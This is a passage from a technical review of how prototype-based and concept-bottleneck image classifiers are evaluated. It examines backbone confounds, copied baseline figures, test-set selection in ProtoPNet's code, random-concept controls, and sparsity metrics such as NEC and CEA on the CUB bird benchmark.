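Both prototype models are far more accurate with ResNet-50 than with ResNet-152, although a larger network would normally be at least as accurate. The ordinary network does not show this gap. Donnelly and colleagues do not separately state how the ordinary network was pretrained, but the pattern suggests that it used ImageNet. If so, most of Deformable ProtoPNet's 7.7-point lead over the ordinary network on ResNet-50 probably comes from iNaturalist. On the other two backbones in this table, the lead is less than one point.

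Willard and colleagues also did not retune the ordinary networks, but copied their accuracies from the 2021 paper. Janusz and colleagues list 84.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50 with ImageNet pretraining, almost six points higher than the copied figure. Willard and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence about how prototype models compare with one another, but not about whether they match ordinary networks.

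A smaller experiment on Stanford Dogs, photographs of 120 breeds, supports the explanation. Willard and colleagues gave each search six days of computing and used only cosine similarity. The rigid model reached 85.4% with DenseNet-161 and 78.8% with VGG-19, but only 66.8% with ResNet-50, the backbone that had done best on birds. They mention no change in pretraining, so the ResNet-50 was presumably the same iNaturalist network. The Stanford Dogs photographs come from ImageNet, which gives the other two backbones a large advantage.

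The comparison table for dogs also has a copying error. It lists Deformable ProtoPNet at 86.5% with DenseNet-161, but the 2021 paper reports that score for ResNet-152. The DenseNet-161 score is 83.7%, which puts the retuned ProtoPNet 1.7 points ahead of Deformable ProtoPNet rather than 1.1 points behind.

### Searching for better prototypes

Willard and colleagues ran a second set of searches that rewarded interpretability as well as accuracy. The search maximised

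accuracy × (sparsity + consistency + stability) / 3

where consistency measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part, and stability how well its match withstands noise. The average of the three measures is the "prototype score". Sparsity is high when a model has few distinct prototypes:

sparsity = (K + K/N) / (P + Pn/N)

Here K is the number of classes, P the number of prototypes, N the number of cells in the grid and n the number of cells in each prototype. For single-cell prototypes, sparsity is K/P, so a CUB model with 400 prototypes has a sparsity of 0.5, and one with 2,000 has 0.1. Giving each of the 400 prototypes four cells lowers the sparsity only to 0.47, because a user still has the same number of pictures to look at.

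The table compares the most accurate model from each search, chosen on the validation images and measured on the test images.

| Prototypes and backbone | Accuracy, first search | Accuracy, joint search | Prototype score, first search | Prototype score, joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid, ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 86.2% | 67.6 | 81.4 |
| Rigid, DenseNet-161 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 60.0 | 73.6 |
| Rigid, VGG-19 | 74.1% | 73.5% | 50.6 | 63.6 |
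| Deformable, ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 84.8% | 39.6 | 49.6 |
| Deformable, DenseNet-161 | 79.1% | 79.5% | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| Deformable, VGG-19 | 74.0% | 75.3% | 17.9 | 33.8 |

The prototype score rose in every case, while accuracy changed little. Willard and colleagues conclude that prototypes can improve without a loss of accuracy, although all three rigid models became slightly less accurate. The loss is larger when prototypes are given more weight in choosing a model. When the researchers chose the rigid ResNet-50 model by the combined objective instead of by accuracy, the prototype score rose to 85.9 and accuracy fell to 83.8%.

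A higher score also does not necessarily mean clearer prototypes. The jointly tuned ResNet-50 model appears to be the one with 253 prototypes, which gives it a sparsity of 0.79. Going from about 2.7 to 1.3 prototypes per species would be enough to produce its entire 13.8-point gain, even if each prototype were no more consistent or stable than before. Having fewer prototypes to read is a separate benefit from having clearer ones. For evidence of clearer meaning, Willard and colleagues rely mainly on pictures of what the prototypes match, and they acknowledge that their score leaves out other desirable qualities.

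The searches also produced many models with similar accuracy but very different prototype scores. Comparing interpretability using one model per design therefore has the same weakness as comparing accuracy that way, since the result may depend more on the models' settings than on their designs.

### Faults in the original code

Some of the problems with published results go back to ProtoPNet's public code, which later projects reused. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, 2023) inspected this code while developing their model, PixPNet. They found that the training script measures accuracy on the test images, compares it with a 70% target and includes it in the names of the saved model files. There is no validation set. The same was true of the public code for the ProtoPNet extensions they examined, partly because some of it derives from the original.

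Carmichael and colleagues say that test accuracy also influenced when training stopped. The excerpts they print contain no automatic stopping rule, but they show that a user could easily pick the saved file with the highest test accuracy.

Carmichael and colleagues list two further faults. First, the layers that ProtoPNet adds to the backbone start from random weights scaled for a ReLU, although the activation that follows is a sigmoid. They do not measure the effect of this separately. Second, the similarity formula loses some numerical precision. They rewrote log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where d is the squared distance, as log(1/(d + ε) + 1), which reduced the mean squared error by up to 29%. But the original error was already around 10⁻¹³ or smaller, too small to explain differences in accuracy.

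Attempts to reproduce ProtoPNet's reported accuracies with the published code and instructions came close but did not succeed. Others reportedly had the same difficulty.

Their own results also show a limit of the equal-budget study. PixPNet uses cosine similarity and a validation set, and with a VGG-19 it averaged 80.1% on uncropped CUB images over ten runs. Willard and colleagues' best VGG-19 model, also chosen on validation images, reached 75.3%. The designs differ, since PixPNet has a simpler prediction head and omits the cluster and separation losses. The image processing differs too. PixPNet trains on random crops, which can make the bird larger, while Willard and colleagues list rotations, distortions and flips but no crops. Their search kept these choices fixed, so 12 days of tuning could not improve them.

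### Making old results repeatable

*CaBRNet, An Open-Source Library For Developing And Evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* (Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues, 2024) presents a library whose version 0.2 supports ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, each in two modes. The default mode uses up-to-date versions of the calculations. The compatibility mode follows the original code operation by operation, so researchers can check whether the new version behaves differently. CaBRNet can also load models trained with the original code, without retraining them.

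Repeating a training run exactly is harder than it sounds. Xu-Darme and colleagues describe several causes of variation:

- Training uses random numbers, and papers often leave out the settings that control them.
- Updates to machine-learning libraries remove functions, so old code may no longer run unchanged.
- Some calculations use different number formats on different kinds of processor.
- Papers may not fully describe how they split and prepared the data.
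- Even the number of images processed at once can slightly change the results, including at test time.

CaBRNet saves the random seed and all settings with each model. It can also save the state of the random number generators during training, so a user can resume a run exactly where it stopped. Xu-Darme and colleagues promise identical results only on the same hardware and software. They started with six ProtoTrees for CUB and plan to publish at least three trained models for every configuration, which would help readers judge whether a difference of half a point is more than chance.

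However, loading an exact copy of a saved model into CaBRNet also carries the original's advantages into the new comparison, such as having been chosen for its test accuracy. Xu-Darme and colleagues argue that retraining older models can waste time and computing power, and that researchers can cite the original papers for accuracy instead. Copying published figures risks errors like those in Willard and colleagues' tables. Janusz and colleagues' table of robustness results probably contains another, since five of the six figures for ProtoTree are identical to those for ProtoPNet.

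### Later comparisons, including transformers

Schlinge and colleagues rebuilt ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and 7-by-7 grid. They tuned the learning rates and training schedules with 50 trials per dataset, then trained each model four times on different parts of the training data. On cropped CUB images, PIP-Net averaged 74.0%, ProtoPNet 70.2% and ProtoPool 67.3%.

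Retuning the models under one budget changes the order of the published results. In the ResNet-50 results listed by Janusz and colleagues, ProtoPool led PIP-Net by 3.5 points, but after retuning it trailed by 6.7 points. The order also depends on the dataset, as ProtoPool was slightly ahead of ProtoPNet on photographs of cars.

Each model trained on about 6,200 images, slightly more than in CUB's usual split, so a smaller training set does not explain the lower accuracies. Schlinge and colleagues expected a drop because their training differed from the original procedures. They kept the original papers' loss weights and the distance-based similarity of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. Willard and colleagues' results suggest that cosine similarity might close much of ProtoPNet's 3.8-point gap to PIP-Net. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* already follows two of their recommendations by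 starting from ProtoPNets with cosine similarity and tuning them systematically with a Bayesian search. It normally picks the one with the best validation accuracy.

Researchers have also compared prototype models built on vision transformers, though with less control over tuning. *PiPViT* (2025) trains all models with the same procedure on four sets of retinal scans. Prototype models with transformer backbones did better on average than those with convolutional ones, but this may be due more to the backbones than to the prototype layers. An ordinary transformer did best, about 3% better than the PiPViT model.

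Using one procedure for every model is not always fair either. *PiPViT* notes that B-cos networks, another interpretable design, normally train for longer than they did in its comparison, which may be why they did worse. In one test, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) avoids this problem by retraining the last layers of a competing transformer model with both the competitor's own recipe and a new one, then keeping whichever version does better on held-out data. But it leaves each competitor on its original backbone, so differences between backbones remain.

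The choice of transformer can also determine how large an improvement looks. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) reports that its method leads earlier prototype models by 2.39 points with the DINO backbone, but by only 0.16 points with its successor, DINOv2. On a test set the size of CUB's, 0.16 points would be about nine images.

The comparison also depends on whether the backbone is frozen. *DisParQ* (2026) tests ProtoQuant and PIP-Net with frozen and fine-tuned backbones on PartImageNet, a dataset with labelled object parts. With frozen backbones, a linear probe on the models' features reached 85.2% for ProtoQuant and 77.8% for PIP-Net. After fine-tuning, ProtoQuant rose to 89.1% and PIP-Net fell to 57.6%, widening the gap from 7.4 to 31.5 points. Fine-tuning also reduced the overlap between ProtoQuant's parts and the labelled parts from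 33.7% to 9.3%.

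## Changing the backbone and the concept list in concept models

Willard and colleagues gave every prototype model the same tuning budget. Tapli and colleagues instead tested concept models built without concept labels, changing the concept list, the backbone and the vision-language model separately. They call their tests and remedies CBM-Suite. In one common type of model, accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the concepts with random strings of letters. A better backbone raised accuracy by at least six points with every vision-language model they tried.

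### Two linear layers in a row

In many of these models, each concept score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features, and each class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Let W_c be the weights of the first step and W_f those of the second. The class scores are then:

W_f W_c b(x) = W b(x), with W = W_f W_c

W is a single table of weights from features to classes, as in a linear probe. Adding constants to either layer or standardising the concept scores does not change this. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant.

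In an invented example, a backbone outputs two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best score for one woodpecker species is 3z₁ + z₂. If the concept layer computes "red crown" as z₁ + z₂ and "barred back" as z₁ − z₂, the head gets this score with weights of 2 and 1. If the concept layer instead computes two meaningless scores, 2z₁ + z₂ and z₂, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give the same result. The two models agree on every photograph, but only the first explains its score with meaningful concepts.

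Despite this equation, the concept list can still limit which classifiers a model can represent. With d features, the head needs d independent concept scores to reproduce every linear classifier. If the example had only the "red crown" score, the head could produce only multiples of z₁ + z₂, which excludes 3z₁ + z₂. The same limit applies if both concepts exist but a sparsity rule lets each class use only one.

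For their label-free model, Oikarinen and colleagues used 4,505 concepts for ImageNet and 2,202 for Places365, a set of photographs of places, with a ResNet-50 backbone that outputs 2,048 features. For CUB, they used 211 concepts and a ResNet-18 that outputs 512 features. Only the two longer lists have more concepts than the backbone has features, so only they could allow a complete collapse, and even there the sparse head uses only 25 to 35 concepts per class. A long list may also produce fewer independent scores than it has phrases. If the scores exactly match those of a vision-language model whose vectors have 768 entries, at most 768 of them are independent.

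A model can still do well by coming close to the best classifier. Srivastava and colleagues calculated how close it gets when the concept layer consists of random, untrained weights. Let w be the weights of one class in a linear classifier on the features, and let λ be the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. With k random concepts, the average squared error in the class score is:

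E(k) ≤ λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

This is because, on average, k random concepts in a space of d features capture k/d of the squared length of w, and the head cannot recover the rest. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound, and 512 remove the error. Accuracy can recover with fewer concepts, because a prediction is correct as long as the right class has the highest score.

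### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested this with two lists of irrelevant concepts. One contained 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "gsankm". The other contained nouns, verbs and adjectives from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio" and "magistrate", but also everyday words like "military". SAIL, a vision-language model, scored the images for each entry, and a concept layer on a ResNet-50 learned to predict those scores.

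Linear models stayed above 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with either list, compared with 87.96% with relevant concepts written by GPT-3. A linear model's accuracy therefore provides almost no evidence that its concepts are relevant.

The proposed remedy is a non-linear step, which the paper's abstract places between the concept scores and the head. The method section instead places it inside the concept layer, which becomes two linear layers with a ReLU between them. The experiments follow the method section, since Tapli and colleagues remove the non-linearity from the concept layer to get the linear version for comparison. With random strings instead of relevant concepts, the non-linear model lost about 25 points on ImageNet100, and its results varied more across ten runs.

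The model still classifies roughly 60% of images correctly from scores for meaningless strings, compared with 1% for guessing. This is possible because a vision-language model turns any string into a vector, and an image's similarity to that vector contains some information about the image. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same with random concepts on handwritten digits. The non-linear step makes accuracy more sensitive to the concept list, but it does not prevent leakage.

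It also does not remove the collapse altogether. The class scores of the non-linear model are:

W_f W₂ ReLU(W₁ b(x))

W_f and W₂ are adjacent linear layers and still multiply into one, so the model is a linear classifier on the hidden features ReLU(W₁ b(x)). With enough independent concepts, the head can compute any linear combination of those features. The concept list probably matters because training adjusts W₁ only to predict the concept scores, so the hidden features can lose information that those scores do not require.

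The non-linear step costs accuracy, which Tapli and colleagues partly recover through distillation. They first train a linear probe on the backbone, then add a loss that pulls the concept model's class scores towards the probe's. Tapli and colleagues report all four combinations for ImageNet100:

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
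| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The probe reached 91.30%. On Places365, distillation improved the non-linear model from 33.64% to 35.44%, still far below the probe's 47.33%. The concept layer is already trained before distillation, so distillation changes only the head and cannot add information to the concept scores. But it can train the head to use leaked information better, and Tapli and colleagues say distilled models need further tests for leakage. A comparison based on accuracy alone would favour the distilled linear model, although linear models are the ones that do nearly as well with random strings.

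### Checking a concept list before training

CBM-Suite also includes a measure of whether a list suits a dataset, which requires no trained concept model. For each image, it takes the 100 concepts with the highest scores, converts the scores into shares pⱼ that add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

H is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, log 100 ≈ 4.61, when all 100 fit equally well. With SAIL's scores on ImageNet100, H averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings.

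The measure is less reliable with other vision-language models. With CLIP, which most published concept models use, the Roman law concepts scored better than the actual bird attributes on the bird photographs (4.422 against 4.456) and slightly better than the relevant concepts on Places365. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless say the relevant lists have the lowest entropy across all datasets and models. A second version of the measure first averages the scores within each class. For three of the four vision-language models, its CUB results match the first version's to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

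In another test, they made a list of three-quarters bird attributes and one-quarter random words, then removed entries one at a time to lower the entropy. They report that 17.9% of the removed entries were random words, compared with 13.7% when they removed entries at random. But random words should make up about 25% of the entries removed at random, because that is their share of the list. The percentages may instead be the shares of all random words that each method removed, in which case the entropy measure does only slightly better than chance.

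### What a better backbone adds

The most useful result for judging published comparisons is a grid of four backbones and four vision-language models. Tapli and colleagues trained a concept model for each combination on ImageNet100, and a linear probe for each backbone:

| Model | ResNet | DINOv2 | Franca | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.30% | 92.72% | 94.10% | 96.56% |
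| Concept model with SigLIP | 90.12% | 91.74% | 93.68% | 96.14% |
| Concept model with CLIP | 89.16% | 92.22% | 93.66% | 95.84% |
| Concept model with FLAIR | 87.00% | 89.68% | 90.08% | 93.84% |
| Concept model with SAIL | 85.56% | 89.28% | 88.40% | 93.56% |

In the SigLIP row, switching from the ResNet to the Perception Encoder raises the concept model's accuracy by 6.02 points, from 90.12% to 96.14%. The same switch raises the accuracy of the probe, which has no concept layer, by 5.26 points. About 87% of the concept model's gain is therefore what any linear classifier would get from the better features. The remaining 0.76 points come from a smaller gap between the concept model and the probe, which shrinks from 1.18 to 0.42 points. Both concept models use the same concept design, so a better design doesn't explain this part of the gain either.

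With the other vision-language models, the probe gains from 66% (SAIL) to 79% (CLIP) as much as the concept model does. If a paper reported only that its concept model scored 96.14% and an older one 90.12%, readers could easily mistake the six-point difference for an effect of the new design.

Changing the vision-language model also affects accuracy, by 2.6 to 5.3 points on a given backbone, but changing the backbone has a larger effect, 6.0 to 8.0 points for a given vision-language model. SAIL produces the least accurate concept model on every backbone, although it separates relevant from irrelevant lists most clearly. On the ResNet, the gap to the probe is 5.7 points with SAIL and 1.2 with SigLIP. The experiment with random strings used SAIL, so it can't show whether SigLIP's concept scores are better or simply preserve more of the image's other information.

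### Scores copied from other papers

Tapli and colleagues do not apply this lesson in their final comparison. They use the best combination of backbone and vision-language model for each dataset, and take the scores of two older models from the original papers:

| Dataset | CBM-Suite | LaBo (copied) | Label-free CBM (copied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 86.73% | 81.00% | 74.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.50% | 86.82% | 65.13% |
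| Places365 | 54.64% | – | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 81.56% | 83.97% | 71.95% |

CBM-Suite uses the Perception Encoder on at least three of the datasets. LaBo used CLIP's ViT-L/14, and the label-free model used smaller ResNets. For CUB, the main text names a ResNet-18 as CBM-Suite's backbone, while the supplement names the Perception Encoder. The supplement is probably right, because Srivastava and colleagues list 76.70% accuracy for a CUB-trained ResNet-18 without a concept layer, and a concept model on such a network would be unlikely to beat that by ten points.

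*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retrained eight earlier concept models on two CLIP backbones with identical data splits. The results can be used to check how much of these gaps comes from the backbone. The table shows accuracy with the ResNet-50, then with the larger ViT-L/14.

| Model | CUB | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 66.8% → 82.0% | 68.1% → 85.9% | 72.1% → 84.1% |
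| Label-free CBM | 58.6% → 77.4% | 68.8% → 86.1% | 67.5% → 79.8% |
| Linear probe | 67.4% → 84.5% | 69.8% → 87.1% | 72.6% → 84.3% |

In the copied scores, LaBo is 21.7 points more accurate than the label-free model on CIFAR-100. When the two share a backbone, the label-free model is ahead by 0.7 or 0.2 points, depending on the backbone. Using its retrained accuracy of 86.1% would also reduce CBM-Suite's lead over it from 27.4 to 6.4 points, and the Perception Encoder may account for part of the remaining lead. On CUB and ImageNet, LaBo still leads the label-free model by 4 to 8 points on both backbones.

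Such mismatches are common. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* reports 84.39% on CUB for a concept model with a DINOv2 backbone and says it outperforms the label-free model, at 74.31%, by over ten points. The two models differ in backbone, and only the new one learned from human-annotated bird attributes. *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does acknowledge that its comparison with three earlier designs involves different backbones.

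Other papers make more careful comparisons. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses the backbones and concept lists of earlier work, then trains a second set of models to compare with transformer-based designs. *V2C-CBM* (2025) reports results for all methods on the same backbone, alongside a linear probe. With ViT-L/14, its probe reached 84.5% on CUB and LaBo reached 81.9%, close to the figures of Zhao and colleagues.

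In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues made a small matched comparison of this kind, training their post-hoc model and an ordinary CBM on CUB with the same frozen ResNet-18, the same concepts and a linear head. The post-hoc model reached 58.8%, the CBM 62.9% and the original network 61.2%. Having labelled concepts for every training image therefore added about four points, much less than the 15-point difference between the two CUB-trained ResNet-18s that later papers compared.

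Models that share a backbone may still not use the same features. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) repeats its main comparison on CLIP's ResNet-50, but the paper's own model and one competitor retrain the last stage of that network. This lets them adapt the features to the task, which gives them an advantage over any model that keeps the features frozen.

### Limiting the number of concepts per class

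If enough random concepts can imitate a linear probe, one solution is to let each class use only a few. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the head:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

C is the number of classes, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. To reach an NEC of 5, they train heads with different sparsity penalties, choose the one closest to the target and delete the smallest weights until the average number of concepts per class is exactly five. Some classes may therefore have more than five and others fewer.

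They also tested whether the five most important concepts are enough to explain a model's predictions without such a limit. On CUB, they kept only the five largest weights for each class, which changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. As expected, it changed only 0.12% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5. A list of five concepts therefore doesn't fully explain the other two models' decisions.

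As a control, they replaced the trained concept layer with random weights. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5.

| Concept layer | CUB, CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.37% | 18.04% | 68.91% | 41.49% |
| Label-free CBM | 31.35% | 52.88% | 53.51% | 60.30% |
| LaBo | 41.97% | 24.27% | – | – |
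| VLG-CBM | 60.38% | 59.74% | 75.79% | 73.15% |

With CLIP's general-purpose features, the limit works as intended, and random concepts do badly. With the backbone trained on CUB, however, random concepts beat the label-free model by 15.4 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM (third column). This contradicts Srivastava and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy at an NEC of 5 is a good measure of the meaning in a concept layer. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30 concepts, random concepts still beat the label-free model, by 73.44% to 69.11%.

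This is probably because the backbone has already learned to separate the 200 species, so a few directions in its feature space are enough to recognise each one. The head can also choose the most useful of the random layer's 512 concepts, which can form about 290 billion different sets of five. NEC counts the concepts the head keeps but not how many it could choose from. De Santis and colleagues found a related weakness in VLG-CBM itself, which stayed accurate with random words as concepts because of how it labels its training images.

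The limit also puts some designs at a disadvantage. LM4CV, a 2023 model, keeps its concept list short and gives every class a weight for every concept. For such a model, an NEC of 5 means five concepts in total for all 200 species. Its accuracy on CUB falls to 3.63%, which is worse than with random concepts, because the random layer can use a different set of five for each class. With its normal list, LM4CV reaches 65.6% on the same backbone in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

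### Penalising long concept lists

A different approach is to count the whole list. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduced concept utilisation efficiency, which relates accuracy to the number of concepts and their average length in letters. Zhao and colleagues object that this score has no clear upper limit and depends on how one words the concepts. They also criticise NEC because it requires changes to training. Their alternative, concept-efficient accuracy (CEA), needs only a model's accuracy and its number of concepts m:

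CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β

Here k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish all classes, which is log₂ of the number of classes, rounded up. CUB has 200 species, so k is 8, because seven concepts distinguish at most 128 classes and eight distinguish up to 256. The paper sets β to 0.25. A model with 70% accuracy and 512 concepts has log₈ 512 = 3 and a CEA of 70 / 3^0.25 = 53.2%. With 10,000 concepts, almost 20 times as many, its CEA would be 48.3%, only about five points lower.

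The next table compares the measures for CLIP's ResNet-50 on CUB. The accuracy at an NEC of 5 comes from Srivastava and colleagues, and the other two columns come from Zhao and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy at NEC = 5 | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 66.8% | 42.0% | 46.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.6% | 31.4% | 45.7% |
| LM4CV | 65.6% | 3.6% | 48.6% |
| VLG-CBM | 68.0% | 60.4% | 51.0% |

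VLG-CBM comes first on all three measures, but its lead over LaBo ranges from 1.2 to 18.4 points across them. LM4CV comes third in accuracy, last with a limit of five concepts and second in CEA. NEC penalises the number of concepts a user must read to understand one class, while CEA penalises the total number in the model.

CEA also has mathematical problems. Zhao and colleagues describe it as bounded, but a model with fewer than k concepts gets a CEA above its accuracy. On CUB, a model with four concepts and 70% accuracy would get a CEA of 77.5%. Soft scores make such small models possible, since each score can carry more information than a yes or no. CEA is also undefined for tasks with two classes, because k is then 1 and a logarithm to base 1 does not exist.

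More importantly, CEA does not measure whether concepts are meaningful. On the ResNet-18 trained on CUB, the random layer with 512 concepts and 68.91% accuracy would have a CEA of 52.4%, while the label-free model, with 53.51% accuracy and the 211 concepts of its original version, would have about 42%.

Zhao and colleagues introduced CEA along with their own model, PS-CBM. Its concepts are generated by GPT-4o from sample images of a class, and those that CLIP scores almost identically are then merged so that several classes can share them. PS-CBM had the highest CEA on all 11 datasets with both backbones. Like VLG-CBM, it allows a concept to be positive only in images of classes that list it, so its compact concept list is not evidence of good grounding.

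PS-CBM was also more accurate than the linear probe, by an average of 2.2 points with the ResNet-50 and 0.6 with ViT-L/14. (These averages are calculated from the individual dataset scores, which the averages printed for the ResNet-50 do not match. LaBo's, for example, should be 75.1% instead of 72.8%.) If PS-CBM's concept layer is linear, as its description suggests, the probe can represent every classifier that PS-CBM can. PS-CBM's lead must then come from training, perhaps because the concept labels help it generalise better, or because the probe was tuned less.

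### Conflicting backbones in the bird baselines

The appendix of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* gives an unusually candid account of trying to trace published baselines. The paper modifies existing concept models by adding a penalty on I(X; C), the information that the concept layer holds about the image. Its main table reports accuracy gains of 0.4 to 4.7 points on CUB.

Kim and colleagues had presented ProbCBM and its competitors as sharing a ResNet-18. The appendix questions this, because the original ordinary CBM used Inception and IntCEM used a ResNet-34. To see how much this matters, the researchers retrained some of the models on different backbones:

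| Model | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntCEM | 75.7% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Soft joint CBM | 68.3% | – | 70.8% |
| Soft joint CBM with penalty | 70.1–70.3% | – | 72.6–72.7% |

For the ordinary CBM, the penalty adds about two points on either backbone, which is the paper's fairest evidence that the method works. But switching from ResNet-18 to Inception adds 2.4 to 2.5 points, so a comparison with mismatched backbones could hide the penalty's gain or make it look roughly twice as large.

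For IntCEM, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* concludes that the backbone makes no significant difference, but acknowledges that a proper test would need more runs. With 5,794 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the half-point difference between the two ResNets could easily be chance. It is less clear whether chance explains the 1.3-point difference between ResNet-18 and Inception. That difference is also nearly as large as the 1.4- and 1.9-point gains that the main table reports for the two versions of the penalty on IntCEM.

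Those gains are measured against the baselines' originally published values, which the main table keeps despite the new runs, "as is standard practice" according to the appendix. The value used for IntCEM, 75.9%, is one that Kim and colleagues had reported for the older CEM. Compared with the researchers' own ResNet-34 run, the gains shrink to 1.1 and 1.6 points. In the appendix, the researchers also treat the similarity between their new IntCEM runs and the published value as support for that value, but the published value is for CEM.

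The ordinary CBM's backbone is also uncertain. The appendix attributes Kim and colleagues' figure of 70.8% to Inception because the ResNet-18 run reached only 68.3%. If that is right, their comparison put ProbCBM at a disadvantage, and with both models on ResNet-18, ProbCBM would lead by 3.5 points instead of 1.0. But the Inception result in the appendix matches the published 70.8% exactly. If it was also copied rather than measured again, it cannot show which backbone produced the original.

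Training time had an even larger effect than the backbone:

| Model | Epochs | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft joint CBM | 100 | 70.8% | 72.6–72.7% |
| Soft joint CBM | 1,000 | 79.5% | 80.6–81.0% |
| ProbCBM | 50 | 70.2% | 70.8–71.0% |
| ProbCBM | 100 | 71.8% | 73.2–73.4% |

The penalty improves the result in every row, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Training the ordinary CBM ten times as long improves its result by 8.7 points, to 79.5%. That is higher than every concept model in the paper's main table, including the best one with the penalty, at 77.8%. The main table uses the ordinary CBM's 100-epoch result, 70.8%, which places it below ProbCBM and IntCEM.

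Not all the figures in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* fit its statement that its reruns came within one standard deviation of the published baselines. IntCEM's ResNet-34 result is 0.3 points from a published value with a standard deviation of 0.2. The main table also gives 76.1% for the autoregressive model, for which Havasi and colleagues had reported 81.7%, although both papers describe 200 epochs of training. This 5.6-point difference is larger than any gain the main table attributes to the penalty on CUB.

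## Where concept models get their accuracy on the bird benchmark

Many concept models identify more than 70% of the birds in CUB, and researchers often promote new designs for gains of one or two percentage points. Saralajew and colleagues asked how much of that accuracy the named concepts can explain. They retrained a joint CBM and a CEM, tested how well the displayed concept scores predict the species, and then built a series of models to find out how information about the species gets into those scores. They found that CEM relies partly on information its scores do not show, and that scores named after a wing or a tail often depend on the bird's head.

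### Two sets of labels that disagree

Most concept models trained on CUB use the species-level concept labels from Koh and colleagues' majority vote instead of the original per-image labels. For the 112 standard concepts, the two sets agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the labels that workers had marked as definite, which excluded almost half of the pairs, agreement rose to just 84%. Unsure workers are therefore not the main cause of the disagreement.

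In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present but the species label is "no". The vote produces this mismatch when only a minority of a species' birds, such as the males, have the feature. In the remaining disagreements, the species label is "yes" but the worker did not mark the concept, often because a leg or tail is hidden. This second kind makes up only about 6% of all pairs, but because most species labels are "no", a "yes" label conflicts with the worker's judgement considerably more often than the overall rate of 18%.

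The workers also made mistakes. Koh and colleagues mention that some called a belly red and others rufous (reddish-brown), and Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of only a bird's head for which a worker had labelled the body and tail. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that the majority vote helps improve performance. For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), 89 new crowdworkers each labelled two test images and stated how sure they were. They rarely chose the colour "buff" even where it was right, and some were overconfident about hidden parts. The paper treats species averages as closer to the truth than these new labels, but does not consider the averages definitive.

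Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that relied on the evidence in each image would match the species labels only about 82% of the time, so the CBM and CEM, which match them about 95% of the time, must partly infer concepts from the species. Their argument is convincing for hidden legs and tails, but 82% is not a strict limit, because some of the disagreements between the per-image labels and the species labels are workers' errors. A CEM trained only on per-image labels matched the species labels 84.1% of the time, slightly more often than the per-image labels did. It may have averaged out some of the errors or recognised the species.

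### What the true concepts can predict

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how well the concepts predict the species by training classifiers on the true concept labels for each image, without the photographs. They tried a linear model, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The neural network did best and identified 37.5% of the test birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. They could not use concept labels assigned per species for this test, because a lookup table would then identify every bird.

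The low figure is less surprising given how often a photograph's labels differ from those of its species. If 18% differ, a typical photograph has about 20 mismatches among its 112 labels, and similar species may differ from each other in fewer than 20 concepts.

The 37.5% figure is a reference point, not an upper limit. A model that learns "curved beak" from thousands of photographs can become more reliable than one worker's judgement of one photograph. Its score can also express how curved a beak is, which a yes-or-no label cannot. Saralajew and colleagues therefore describe 37.5% as the centre of a "reference band", but they do not say how wide the band is. A model with 75% accuracy may have legitimate visual evidence that the labels lack, so exceeding the reference does not by itself show that its concept scores are misleading.

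### Predictions that bypass the displayed scores

If a model's displayed scores determine its prediction, a classifier given only those scores should be about as accurate as the model. Saralajew and colleagues tested this with linear probes. They trained the CBM and CEM three times on each set of labels, using a ResNet-18 and uncropped photographs. The table shows species accuracy.

| Model and labels | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on CEM's vectors |
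|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
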